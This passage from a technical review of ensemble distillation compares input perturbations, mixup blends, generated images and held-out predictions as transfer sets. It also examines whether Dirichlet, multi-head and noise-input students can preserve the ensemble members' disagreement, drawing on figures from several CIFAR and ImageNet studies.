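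The gains nearly disappeared on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Two ResNet-50 teachers had an NLL of 0.862, and TDiv−SDiv lowered the student's NLL from 0.902 to 0.898. A plausible reason is that networks of this size fit ImageNet much less closely than CIFAR, so the teachers already disagree on the training images and perturbing the images adds less disagreement.

LatentBE produces a single averaged network with no members left to disagree, so its better NLL reflects only a better average prediction. Nam and colleagues also trained ordinary BatchEnsemble students with TDiv−SDiv, and these keep their subnetworks. These students' NLL after scaling was 0.798, against 0.863 without the perturbation, but the averaged student did better, at 0.772. The perturbation therefore helped the student, and on ordinary test images the student did not need separate subnetworks to benefit.

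### When more disagreement makes the student worse

A perturbation can produce a lot of disagreement and still harm the student. Nam and colleagues replaced the random weights in ODS with the true class, which turns the step into a standard adversarial perturbation that always increases the classification loss. On CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy was 93.32%, compared with 93.98% for plain distillation, and its NLL after scaling was 0.194, compared with 0.188.

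In the two-teacher example, the adversarial step is the same as the ODS step that revealed the disagreement, but ODS takes it only half of the time and an adversarial perturbation always does. With adversarial perturbations, the student would see the region around (1, 0) only at points where teacher A predicts the wrong class. Mixing in steps that leave the teachers confident and correct may help, because the student also has to learn where they agree. ConfODS, which takes smaller steps on images that are already uncertain, provides some support for this, but its benefit was too small to be conclusive.

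The rerun by Penso and colleagues poses a more serious challenge. They distilled their 120 posterior samples into BatchEnsemble students, using all three perturbations from the 2021 paper.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 agreement rate | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 120 | 94.41% | 86.08% | 77.79% | 71.97% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.27% | 95.88% | 72.44% | 85.97% |
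| ODS | 89.35% | 95.51% | 71.85% | 87.90% |
| ConfODS | 89.55% | 95.49% | 72.33% | 88.73% |

ODS gave slightly lower accuracy than Gaussian noise on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 its subnetworks agreed slightly more often. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so all three perturbations seem to have worked about equally well.

On STL-10, the three students had agreement rates of 86.6% to 86.7%, slightly below the ensemble's 87.85%. This is weak evidence that they learned the teachers' disagreement, because their accuracy was only 73% to 74%, compared with 81.84% for the ensemble. Subnetworks that make many errors of their own will disagree even if they have learned nothing from the teachers.

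The rerun doesn't refute the original result, since its conditions were much less favorable to the method. One-to-one distillation needs a subnetwork for every member, but memory limited Penso and colleagues to eight subnetworks for 120 samples, in batches of 32 images, and even this needed a larger graphics card than their other experiments did. They trained on 80% of the data and used a different network. They also compared the method with one of their own, although they did search over learning rates and batch sizes for it. Their comparison includes no BatchEnsemble student distilled without perturbation, so it can't show whether any of the three perturbations helped.

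Still, the rerun shows that the advantage of ODS over plain noise is fragile. A method that depends on a particular ensemble size, batch size or architecture is hard to recommend without testing it on the task at hand. Nam and colleagues call the lack of a theoretical guarantee arguably the most critical limitation of their 2021 method.

### Training time

Perturbing the inputs slows distillation because the teachers cannot label the images in advance, as with the altered copies of Englesson and Azizpour. ODS draws new weights at every step, and TDiv−SDiv depends on the student's current state, so every ensemble member must process each new perturbed image, in addition to the passes that compute the perturbation.

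On CIFAR-100 with four teachers, the 2022 paper reports the following training times on one graphics card:

- 1.6 hours for ordinary distillation into a single network
- 3.3 hours for LatentBE without perturbation
- 5.3 hours for LatentBE with TDiv−SDiv

The perturbation added about 60% to the time needed to distill the same student. Training the four teachers took 6.2 hours, so the whole procedure took only about 20% longer, 11.5 hours instead of 9.5. The finished student is no slower, and two more hours of training matter little for a model that will make millions of predictions. The extra time matters more with large ensembles, and Penso and colleagues give it as a reason for looking for another method.

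### The size of the step

Both papers from Nam's group used one fixed step size in all their experiments. In the 2022 paper, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1/255, and the other perturbations have the same expected length, √D/255, or about 0.22 for a CIFAR image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this shifts each value by about one brightness level out of 255, which is invisible. Such a small shift can matter along a teacher's gradient, but unsurprisingly, the same amount of random noise did not.

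Recent work on language models suggests that the size of the perturbation deserves more attention. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch to match one larger teacher on text with perturbed tokens. One perturbation adds random amounts of eight other tokens to each input token, with a strength σ. They used it only in an early part of training and finished on ordinary text.

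The noise lowered the final loss on clean text only within a limited range of strengths. For a student with half a billion parameters, σ = 0.75 worked best and gained 0.012 nats over standard distillation. At σ = 0.4, the noise raised the teacher's own loss by only 0.07 nats, so the targets were close to the ones the student already had. At σ = 1.2, it raised the teacher's loss by 3.5 nats, and the student did worse than with standard distillation. For a smaller student with a different teacher, σ = 0.4 worked best. Cai and colleagues found these values by trying many and say they have no principled way to predict them.

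They also tested whether the gain came merely from softer targets, a concern that temperature scaling also raises about ConfODS. Softening the teacher's predictions on clean text to the same average entropy gained at most 0.003 nats, compared with 0.015 for the noise, averaged over three runs. Perturbing only the teacher's input kept about 90% of the gain, and perturbing only the student's input kept about a third. The benefit therefore came mostly from the teacher's predictions on unusual inputs, which ODS and TDiv−SDiv are also designed to exploit.

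These experiments used a single teacher, so there was no disagreement to transfer, and Cai and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text and accuracy on downstream tasks. The experiments show that random noise can work when its strength suits the model. For ensembles of image classifiers, the check described for auxiliary data would also help in choosing the step size. The members would be run on training images perturbed at several step sizes, and their disagreement and accuracy recorded at each. Their disagreement on held-out images is a natural target, but the step is too large if their averaged prediction starts to become incorrect.

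## Mixed images and held-out predictions

Perturbations such as ODS need the members' gradients, and the members have to run again on every perturbed image. Penso and colleagues wanted a method that needed less computation, for fields where even unlabeled data are scarce. In medical imaging, even an unlabeled scan takes an expensive machine, and hospitals can't readily share it for privacy reasons. They tried two methods that need no new data, blending pairs of training images and having each member label only images it had not trained on.

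### Blending two training images

Zhang and colleagues introduced the blending method, called mixup, in 2018 for ordinary training. It takes two training images xᵢ and xⱼ and averages them pixel by pixel:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a dog become something like a double exposure in which the cat is easier to see. In ordinary training, the label is a blend too, here 70% cat and 30% dog. In distillation, the members' predictions on x̃ take its place.

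The members disagree on blends of two photographs because training fixes their predictions on the originals but not the point between them where the predictions switch classes. Suppose member A gives "cat" the probability σ(20(λ − 0.4)) and member B gives it σ(20(λ − 0.6)), where λ is the cat photograph's weight in the blend. Both classify the original photographs correctly with more than 99.9% confidence. At λ = 0.5, A gives "cat" 0.88 and B gives it 0.12, and their knowledge uncertainty is 0.33 nats. At λ = 0.95, their knowledge uncertainty is 0.0003 nats.

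A blend also stays fairly close to real photographs, which matters because the student has to work on real photographs later. Penso and colleagues drew λ from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, so most values are near 0 or 1. About 42% of such blends are at least 99% one photograph, and only about 6% have λ between 0.4 and 0.6, the range where the two members in the example predict different classes. Most of the transfer set therefore looks much like the training set, and a minority of the images provides most of the new disagreement.

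On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's agreement rate was 88.56% on the blends, compared with 97.53% on the training images and 71.97% on the test images. If the nearly pure blends have the same agreement rate as the training images, the rate on the remaining blends must be about 82%. The same calculation gives about 85% for CIFAR-10, where the rate on test images is 86.08%. For STL-10 it gives about 93%, well above the 87.85% on test images, so mixup exposes much less of the disagreement there.

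### What the blends do for the student

Penso and colleagues made 300,000 blends for CIFAR-100, 150,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for STL-10. The ensemble labeled each blend once, which took 36 million forward passes for CIFAR-100. They then trained two kinds of student, one that takes random noise as an extra input and one that outputs a Dirichlet distribution.

| Student | Dataset | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, blends | ECE, training images | ECE, blends |
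|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-input | STL-10 | 65.06% | 80.94% | 5.00% | 2.55% |
| Noise-input | CIFAR-10 | 92.58% | 93.68% | 1.92% | 0.78% |
| Noise-input | CIFAR-100 | 68.34% | 74.56% | 9.61% | 2.07% |
| Dirichlet | STL-10 | 72.23% | 78.40% | 11.96% | 7.68% |
| Dirichlet | CIFAR-10 | 90.35% | 90.83% | 6.80% | 5.74% |
| Dirichlet | CIFAR-100 | 71.16% | 68.78% | 14.51% | 15.86% |

The noise-input student improved on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, it closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap to the ensemble, which scored 77.79%. The Dirichlet student improved on STL-10 but got worse on CIFAR-100. Its slight gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between runs.

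The noise-input student also kept more disagreement on two of the datasets when it was taught on blends. On the CIFAR-100 test images, its agreement rate fell from 97.58% to 88.20%, almost exactly the ensemble's rate on the blends. The student taught on training images had likewise ended up with the ensemble's rate on those images. Two draws of noise give different labels for about 12% of the test images, compared with 28% for two ensemble members. On CIFAR-10, the student's agreement rate fell from 99.16% to 93.71%, compared with the ensemble's 86.08%.

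On STL-10, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points while the agreement rate stayed at 97.2%, so the gain can't come from recovered disagreement. It more likely comes from the larger number of inputs. The STL-10 ensemble had only 4,000 training images, which alone give a student very little to learn from, and blending gave the student 25 times as many inputs. Some of the accuracy gain on the other datasets probably has the same cause, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much disagreement mixup preserves.

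### Blends compared with real unlabeled photographs

STL-10 includes a large set of unlabeled photographs, so blended images can be compared directly with real auxiliary data. The noise-input student, trained on blended images, averaged 80.61% accuracy over three runs. A Dirichlet student that also trained on the unlabeled photographs reached 80.78% and had a better ECE, 1.20% against 3.41%.

That comparison changes both the student and the inputs. With the Dirichlet student for both, real photographs gave higher accuracy than blends on STL-10 (80.78% against 78.40%) and much lower ECE (1.20% against 7.68%). Blends gave about 70% of the accuracy gain from real photographs and about 40% of the ECE improvement.

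Real photographs lost their advantage when they came from a different dataset. On CIFAR-10, the Dirichlet student was 91.05% accurate with photographs from CIFAR-100 and 90.83% accurate with blends. On CIFAR-100, neither photographs from CIFAR-10 nor blends helped, and the student's accuracy was 70.68% with the photographs, 68.78% with blends and 71.16% with neither. Unlabeled images from the same source as the training data are therefore worth using if available, and mixup is a reasonable substitute.

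### Stronger augmentation with a single teacher

Much more research has used altered images to distill a single teacher than to distill an ensemble. This research shows how to use blended images most effectively, but it doesn't measure disagreement.

In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) treat distillation as matching two functions at as many points as possible. The teacher and student must receive exactly the same altered image. Because the teacher labels the altered image itself, the alterations can be severe, and they draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1. This raises the share of blends with λ between 0.4 and 0.6 to 20%, from about 6% under the Beta distribution above. With an ensemble as the teacher, this would probably expose considerably more disagreement, though the targets would also be harder to fit.

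In one experiment, a ResNet-50 student learned from a much larger ImageNet classifier with 83.0% accuracy. The student's accuracy rose from 80.30% after 300 passes through the data to 82.31% after 9,600. With targets computed once in advance, the student started to overfit after about 600 passes. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, students with fixed targets reached a much lower training loss than students trained on fresh blends of the images, but did worse on new images. The students trained on fresh blends didn't overfit even after a million passes.

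Penso and colleagues also computed their targets in advance, but they used the blended images themselves, so the teacher and student saw the same images. They trained the student for 200 epochs, comparing it with eight randomly chosen ensemble members at a time. Generating new blends during training would therefore take 480 million forward passes on CIFAR-100 instead of 36 million.

The benefit of long training may not carry over to every field. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports results that contradict it for models trained on text. Distilling on a very large amount of text matched ordinary training on that text when the teacher was well chosen, and did worse with other teachers. These experiments used no altered inputs, so they provide little evidence about blends.

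Wang, Lohit and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes a "Good" Data Augmentation in Knowledge Distillation*, asked which alterations teach a student best. Their argument depends on how strongly the loss on an altered image correlates with the loss on the original. Suppose we add one altered copy of every image to the transfer set. If the alteration changes nothing, the average loss varies as much from one sampled set to another as before. If the losses on copy and original have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, and if they are uncorrelated it falls by half. A smaller variance makes the training loss a better guide to the loss on new images.

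Wang and colleagues estimated this without training a student by averaging the teacher's probabilities over 640 altered images and measuring how much that average varied between samples. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a lower value went with a lower test loss for the student. Mixup did better on this measure than flips, crops and cut-out patches, and CutMix did best. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another, so every pixel comes from a real photograph. Wang and colleagues also kept only the half of the CutMix images on which the teacher's prediction had the highest entropy.

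For one pair of networks on CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation gave a student 67.37% accuracy. Adding CutMix raised this to 68.79%, then selecting by entropy raised it to 69.49%, and training four times as long raised it to 70.47%. Ordinary distillation for the longer time gave 68.77%.

Neither the measure nor the selection rule was designed for ensembles. The measure shows how much a teacher's predictions vary from image to image, while knowledge uncertainty depends on how much the members differ on the same image. High entropy can come from uncertainty that the members share as well as from their disagreement. Selecting by knowledge uncertainty instead of entropy would not require running the members again, because they have already labeled every image.

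Stanton and colleagues used mixup with their CIFAR-100 ensemble, drawing λ uniformly. The mixup student matched the ensemble on 86% of test images, their best result. At a temperature of 1, it also had a lower NLL than its teachers. But students taught by a different ensemble often matched these teachers nearly as well, so part of the 86% reflects only that good classifiers tend to give the same right answers.

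If the student is to learn from the ensemble's disagreement on blended images, the members shouldn't train on blends. Wang and colleagues trained their teachers without mixup or CutMix and used these only for distillation. They mention a study that did the reverse and found that such teachers made students worse. Ensemble members trained on blends would also probably agree on them more, because the blends would be familiar.

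### Generated images

A generative model trained on the original images can supply any number of new ones. Penso and colleagues tried this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. They report that students trained on the GAN's images did not transfer well to real photographs, but give no numbers or explanation.

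This is probably because the generated images differ from photographs in ways the student comes to rely on. Stanton and colleagues had better results with a GAN, mixing one generated image with every four real ones. In their comparison of alterations, generated images and mixup gave the most accurate students. Enlarging the transfer set with generated images made a student of a three-member ensemble slightly more accurate, but made a student of a single network less accurate. Real images in every batch may keep the student from depending on the generator's flaws. The blends of Penso and colleagues include many nearly pure photographs, which may serve the same purpose.

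Low realism is not always a problem, however. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Is Synthetic Data From Diffusion Models Ready for Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled classifiers using only images from diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They found that students learned better from less realistic images, and that relatively weak classifiers made better teachers. Frank and Davis also trained a student well on computer-drawn textures. The failure in Penso and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from their generator, or from how little variety it produced.

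More recent work chooses which images to generate. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to alter training images until the teacher is confident about the right class and the student is not. In one example, the student learns to classify men and women from a training set that contains only older, non-blond men and young, blond women. It learns to rely on age and hair color, and the generated images include cases where those cues fail.

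The method assumes that the teacher is right about the generated images, and it uses only one teacher. An ensemble would need a different target: images on which the members disagree but the student's predictions don't. TDiv−SDiv has the same target, but its small pixel changes can't turn a blond woman into a gray-haired one. A diffusion model could make much larger changes, but would need much more computation per image. *Understanding the Effect of Data Augmentation on Knowledge Distillation* (2023) recommends altered data over synthesized data for that reason. Some recent work on ensembles changes the student instead. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) attributes the poor results of mean distillation to the difficulty of fitting the uncertainty into a single network, and proposes a student ensemble to fix this.

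### Predictions on images the members never saw

Another remedy is to train the student on the members' predictions for images they didn't train on. The easiest way to get such images is to set some aside. Penso and colleagues had 10,000 CIFAR-100 validation images that the ensemble hadn't seen, and the members' agreement rate on them was 70.67%, close to the rate on the test images. But a student trained only on these images was 54.13% accurate, because 10,000 images are too few. On CIFAR-10, the same approach gave a student an agreement rate of 83.60%, close to the ensemble's 86.08%. But the student's accuracy was only 82.64%, compared with 94.41% for the ensemble, so many of its disagreements must have been its own mistakes.

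Cross-validation avoids this waste. Penso and colleagues split the training set into ten parts, or folds, and trained 12 networks on each combination of nine. Of the resulting 120 networks, 12 were not trained on any given image. Only those 12 supply the student's targets for that image, so the student can train on the whole training set.

They also tried bagging, where each network trains on its own random resample of the images. Each image is missing from about 37% of these resamples, and only networks that didn't train on it can label it. With 120 resamples and one network for each, about 44 networks can label an image. With ten resamples and 12 networks for each, the average is the same, but the number varies much more between images. About 1% of the images appear in all ten resamples, so no network can label them.

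On CIFAR-100, the held-out predictions were fairly similar to predictions on test images. With ten folds, the agreement rate was 78.95% on held-out images and 72.81% on test images. With 120 resamples, the rates were 69.13% and 67.68%. The gap was probably larger with folds because the 12 networks that label an image all trained on the same data, while any two of the 120 resampled networks trained on different data. On STL-10, the gap with ten folds was much larger, with 91.86% agreement on held-out images and 80.45% on test images.

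The next table gives the CIFAR-100 accuracy of noise-input students taught with each ensemble and transfer set. The top row is for the original ensemble, whose members all trained on the same data.

| Ensemble | Ensemble's accuracy | Student, training images | Student, held-out predictions | Student, blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data | 77.79% | 68.34% | – | 74.56% |
| Ten folds | 77.70% | 66.43% | 67.73% | 74.99% |
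| Ten resamples | 74.78% | 68.53% | 67.55% | 73.73% |
| 120 resamples | 75.16% | 69.12% | 68.95% | 74.26% |

Students trained on held-out predictions reached 67.6% to 69.0% accuracy, far below the 74.56% reached with blended images and the original ensemble. The gap is partly because fewer members predict each image and the members are weaker. With ten folds, averaging only 12 members lowered the ensemble's accuracy on held-out images to 74.52%. Bagging lowered the whole ensemble's accuracy by 2.6 to 3 percentage points because each network trained on fewer distinct images.

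But these reasons can't explain most of the shortfall. The ten-fold ensemble was as accurate on test images as the original, and a student taught by all 120 of its members on the training images was no better than one taught by 12 on held-out images. Every student taught on blends reached about 74% or more, whichever ensemble taught it. A likelier cause is the number of different inputs, since the held-out scheme has 50,000 and mixup had 300,000. The experiments with fixed targets by Beyer and colleagues support this explanation, because a student that repeatedly sees the same images with the same targets tends to overfit.

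The agreement rates on the test images tell a different story.

| Ensemble | Members | Student, training images | Student, held-out predictions | Student, blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data | 71.97% | 97.58% | – | 88.20% |
| Ten folds | 72.81% | 86.43% | 80.39% | 84.51% |
| Ten resamples | 65.53% | 76.06% | 67.27% | 68.95% |
| 120 resamples | 67.68% | 76.88% | 69.08% | 72.53% |

With held-out predictions, students of the resampled ensembles came within 2 percentage points of their teachers' agreement rate, but as on CIFAR-10, their low accuracy makes this hard to interpret. The students trained on blends are easier to compare because their accuracies are nearly equal. The agreement rate was 88.20% for the student of the original ensemble and 72.53% for the student of the 120 resampled networks, only 5 points above its teachers' rate.

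Bagging therefore changes what the student can learn even without held-out targets. Each network has never seen 37% of the training images, so the members of the 120-resample ensemble agree on only 79.97% of the training labels, compared with 97.53% for the original ensemble. The bagged ensemble is weaker, but the student trained on blended images lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, and its ECE was 3.22%, compared with 2.07%. Bagging worked much worse on STL-10. The student of the 120 resampled networks was 76.34% accurate with blended images, down from 80.94%, and its agreement rate was 95.64%, compared with 70.49% for its teachers.

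Schemes that use held-out predictions suit large ensembles better than small ones. If five networks each leave out a different one of five folds, each image has only one held-out prediction, so there is no disagreement to measure. If the five train on resamples instead, about 61% of the images have at least two networks that haven't seen them.

Penso and colleagues suggest applying mixup to the held-out images but did not try it. With ten folds, both images in a blend would have to come from the same fold, because each network has only one fold held out. Each fold of 5,000 images still gives about 12.5 million pairs. With 120 resamples, any two images could be blended, and on average about 16 networks would have been trained on neither. The student would get many more inputs than the held-out images alone provide, and its teachers for each blend would not have been trained on either image.

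## Whether the student can represent the disagreement it is shown

Inputs that provoke disagreement help only if the student can represent it. The mixup experiment of Penso and colleagues separates this ability from the choice of inputs, because their noise-input and Dirichlet students trained on the same blends. On the CIFAR-100 test images, the agreement rate was 71.97% for the ensemble, 88.20% for the noise-input student and 100.0% for the Dirichlet student.

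The blends gave both students the same disagreement to learn, but the Dirichlet student kept none that was large enough to change a label. Better inputs can't help a student that can't represent the disagreement they reveal.

### Students that match only the average

Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give a mean student the same target as two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5). If an auxiliary set contains a thousand photographs of each kind, a perfect mean student outputs (0.5, 0.5) for all two thousand. No choice of transfer set can restore the distinction, because averaging removes it before the student receives its target.

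The student's output still limits how much the members can disagree, since knowledge uncertainty is never larger than total uncertainty. If a perfect student outputs (0.99, 0.01), its total uncertainty is 0.056 nats and the members must nearly agree. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5), their knowledge uncertainty can be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. The mean student is therefore least informative about disagreement on the inputs where people most want to know about it.

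### What a Dirichlet can describe

A Dirichlet student assigns a density to every possible prediction π = (π₁, …, π_K):

p(π) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K)) · π₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ π_K^(α_K−1).

The loss given earlier for these students is minus the average logarithm of this density at the members' predictions. At its minimum, every class c satisfies

ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀) = (1/M) Σₘ ln pₘ(c),

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. A Dirichlet has just one number, α₀, to set the spread around its mean, so it can't describe two separate clusters of predictions.

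Suppose there are three classes, half of the members predict (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the other half predict (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The best-fitting Dirichlet has parameters of about (0.33, 0.33, 0.19). Its mean gives the third class a probability of 0.23, although every member gives that class 0.01. Its total uncertainty is 1.07 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, while the ensemble's is 0.74. The Dirichlet's expected entropy, which should represent data uncertainty, is 0.50 nats instead of the ensemble's 0.11, so it describes members that are much less confident than the real ones.

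This happens because maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the members' predictions to the student's Dirichlet. This divergence is very large if the Dirichlet puts almost no density on some member's prediction, but putting density where there are no predictions adds much less to it. A single Dirichlet fitted to two distant clusters of predictions therefore also covers a large region that contains none.

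Malinin and colleagues explain their CIFAR-10 students' uncertainties by how well a Dirichlet fits the members' predictions. On familiar images, the predictions lie close together and a Dirichlet fits them well. The students' uncertainties on these images matched the ensemble's, apart from a longer tail of uncertain images. On OOD images, the predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, and the students' uncertainties were consistently too high. Auxiliary data raised the students' total and data uncertainty further. It made the distribution of their knowledge uncertainty more like the ensemble's, but the values were still higher.

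In the three-class example, where the members confidently contradict each other, fitting the Dirichlet slightly lowers the knowledge uncertainty, from 0.63 to 0.57 nats. Fitting can raise it when the members favor the same class with very different confidence. For example, two members at (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.9, 0.1) have a knowledge uncertainty of 0.036 nats, and the best-fitting Dirichlet has 0.054. The fit depends on the average log probability, which is much more sensitive than the entropy to the difference between 0.0001 and 0.1.

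The overestimate did little harm to OOD detection, because it pushed OOD images further from familiar ones, but it prevented the students from keeping the ensemble's calibration. Malinin and colleagues suggest a mixture of Dirichlets, which could place a separate peak on each cluster. The problem also affects the choice of inputs, because a single Dirichlet is worst at describing the images that cause the strongest disagreement.

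### Temperature annealing

A Dirichlet student also needs a high starting temperature to begin learning at all, so it can fail before the shape of its distribution matters. Malinin and colleagues divide the members' logits by the temperature T and compute the student's Dirichlet parameters as exp(z_c/T), where z_c is the student's raw output for class c.

At T = 10, members at (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) become (0.666, 0.334) and (0.334, 0.666). An untrained student outputs roughly a smooth hump around the center, which covers both. But their knowledge uncertainty drops from 0.685 to 0.056 nats, so a student that stayed at this temperature would learn that the members hardly differ. The CIFAR-10 students therefore trained for 30 epochs at T = 10, 30 while T declined steadily to 1, and 30 at T = 1.

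In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025), VGG-16 Dirichlet students trained with a fixed temperature of 2.5 and an ordinary learning-rate schedule classified only 74.56% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With the annealing recipe, they reached 91.13%, close to the 91.79% of a single network trained without distillation. The recipe also changes the learning-rate schedule, so annealing may not explain all of the improvement. Students using a pretrained ResNet-50 still reached only 80.38% with the recipe, and their accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points between runs.

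Annealing is specific to the Dirichlet loss. When Malinin and colleagues tried it on mean distillation, the students classified less accurately.

### Samples that agree, rankings that work

The Dirichlet students of Penso and colleagues had agreement rates between 99.88% and 100.0% on all three datasets, with or without auxiliary data. The Dirichlet's limited shape explains only a small part of this, because a suitable Dirichlet existed for each image and the students did not learn it. Penso and colleagues fitted a Dirichlet directly to the 120 members' predictions on each test image. Samples from these Dirichlets agreed on 77.06% of CIFAR-100 images, about 5 points above the members' own rate, and on 90.66% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 86.08% for the members.

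Such a student can still rank images by uncertainty. For large parameters, a Dirichlet's knowledge uncertainty is approximately

(K − 1) / (2(α₀ + 1)).

Suppose two images in a two-class problem both have a mean prediction of (0.7, 0.3), but α₀ is 1,000 for the familiar image and 100 for the unfamiliar one. Samples for the unfamiliar image vary by about 0.05 around 0.7, so they almost never fall below 0.5, and both images have an agreement rate of nearly 100%. Their knowledge uncertainties are 0.0005 nats for the familiar image and 0.005 for the unfamiliar one. If all images behaved like these two, the student's knowledge uncertainty would separate familiar from unfamiliar images with a perfect AUROC, even though its samples almost never disagreed about the label.

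This makes the two findings compatible, but nobody has shown both in the same student. The good rankings come from Malinin and colleagues, whose students had too much uncertainty on OOD images. Penso and colleagues trained a Dirichlet student on the CIFAR-100 training images, and its ECE was 14.51%, compared with 4.9% for the corresponding student of Malinin and colleagues. Part of the near-perfect agreement may therefore come from unsuccessful training.

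### Proxy targets for many classes

Training gets harder as the number of classes grows. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) reports that students trained with the Dirichlet likelihood did not begin to converge on ImageNet's 1,000 classes or on translation with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens.

They trace the problem to the gradient with respect to the student's raw output for class c, which is

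α_c · (ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σₘ ln pₘ(c)).

Suppose an untrained Dirichlet student outputs 1 for all 1,000 parameters, and the ensemble members give the true class a probability of 0.9999 and share the rest evenly. The gradient is −7.5 for the true class and +8.6 for each of the other 999 classes, so the unlikely classes' gradients add up to over a thousand times the size of the true class's. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the two would be equal in size. The Dirichlet student therefore learns to fit tiny differences between unlikely classes' probabilities, such as whether a member gave "goldfish" one in a million or one in ten million, before it learns which class is right.

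Ryabinin and colleagues replace the members' predictions with a single Dirichlet, the proxy, computed from the ensemble in advance. Its parameters are

β_c = β₀ · p̄(c) + 1, with β₀ = (K − 1) / (2 · (1/M) Σₘ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)).

The further the members lie from their average, the smaller β₀ is and the wider the proxy. The student then minimizes KL(student ‖ proxy). Maximum likelihood uses the reverse direction, KL(proxy ‖ student), in which the unlikely classes would still dominate the gradient.

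The proxy does not represent clusters of predictions, because Ryabinin and colleagues wanted only the average prediction and a spread that ranks inputs in the same order as the ensemble. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the proxy is a Dirichlet with parameters (1.49, 1.49), which peaks at (0.5, 0.5), a prediction no member made. Its knowledge uncertainty is 0.14 nats, compared with 0.368 for the ensemble.

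Ryabinin and colleagues found that the proxy achieved that ranking. With ten ResNet-50 networks, its AUROC was within 0.002 of the ensemble's on all four sets of altered or unfamiliar images they tried. But the student didn't always learn the ranking. On ImageNet-O, the hardest of the four sets, the AUROC for knowledge uncertainty was 0.627 for the ensemble, 0.629 for the proxy and 0.532 for the student. The Dirichlet form can't be responsible for that gap, because the proxy is a Dirichlet too. The student trained only on ImageNet's training images, so a lack of other inputs is a plausible cause, but Ryabinin and colleagues did not vary the transfer set.

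### One subnetwork for each member

One-to-one students copy each ensemble member separately, so they don't need to assume a shape for the distribution of predictions. Hydra, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a shared body that computes features and one head per member that predicts from them. BatchEnsemble shares nearly all weights in every layer. Both can represent clusters of predictions, and both preserve which member made which prediction. If one head calls two neighbouring objects pedestrians and another calls both of them shadows, the student preserves the correlation between the two objects' predictions. A Dirichlet student has a separate distribution for each input, so it cannot represent this correlation.

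A multi-head student grows with the number of members, and with the number of classes if the heads are separate. A ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet has about 2 million weights in its final layer, so ten heads would need 20 million, nearly as many as the whole network. Ryabinin and colleagues add that a multi-head student has to split into heads at an early layer to work well, which makes it larger still. Penso and colleagues' Hydra student with 120 heads took up 3.95 gigabytes, compared with 5.12 for the ensemble. Even so, its agreement rate on CIFAR-100 was 93.80%, far above the ensemble's 71.97%.

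One-to-one students for regression, where the output is a number, lose spread as well. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* tested how often the true value fell inside a model's 95% interval. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the teachers' intervals contained it 96.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the student Hydra and 90.9% for the student BatchEnsemble. The paper argues that small networks vary less than large ones and that sharing weights reduces the variation further.

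LatentBE averages several subnetworks into one so that only one network has to be run, but this also removes their explicit disagreement. If two subnetworks would output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their logits are opposite, and a network halfway between them would output something close to (0.5, 0.5). It would give the same output if both subnetworks had been unsure, so, like a mean student, it can't distinguish disagreement from shared uncertainty. The method also works only if training keeps the subnetworks similar enough to average, which conflicts with the aim of making them differ.

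### Noise in place of members

A student that takes random noise as an extra input can imitate any number of ensemble members with one set of weights. Penso and colleagues add three channels of noise to the image and more noise at five points inside the network, and training adjusts the strength of the noise at each point. One draw of noise, applied to many images, acts as one ensemble member, but no draw corresponds to a particular member of the real ensemble. The loss therefore has to compare the student's whole set of predictions with the ensemble's.

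They do this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a batch of B images, they join member i's predictions on all of them into one long vector Pᵢ, and do the same for draw j of the noise to get Qⱼ. With 64 images and 100 classes, each vector has 6,400 entries. The loss is

MMD² = (1/M²) Σᵢ,ⱼ [ k(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) + k(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) − 2k(Pᵢ, Qⱼ) ],

where k is a measure of similarity that is high for vectors that are close together. The loss is zero if the two sets are the same. It is high if the student's draws resemble each other but not the members.

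Joining the images in the loss makes the student learn how its predictions on different images are related, as well as the spread on each. Suppose member A predicts "cat" for two photographs and member B predicts "dog" for both. One draw of the student's noise predicts "cat" then "dog", and another predicts "dog" then "cat". Let k be 1 for identical vectors and 0 otherwise. If the loss treats each photograph separately, the members and the draws both give one "cat" and one "dog" on each photograph, and the loss is 0. If it joins the photographs, no draw matches any member, and the loss is (2 + 2 − 0)/4 = 1.

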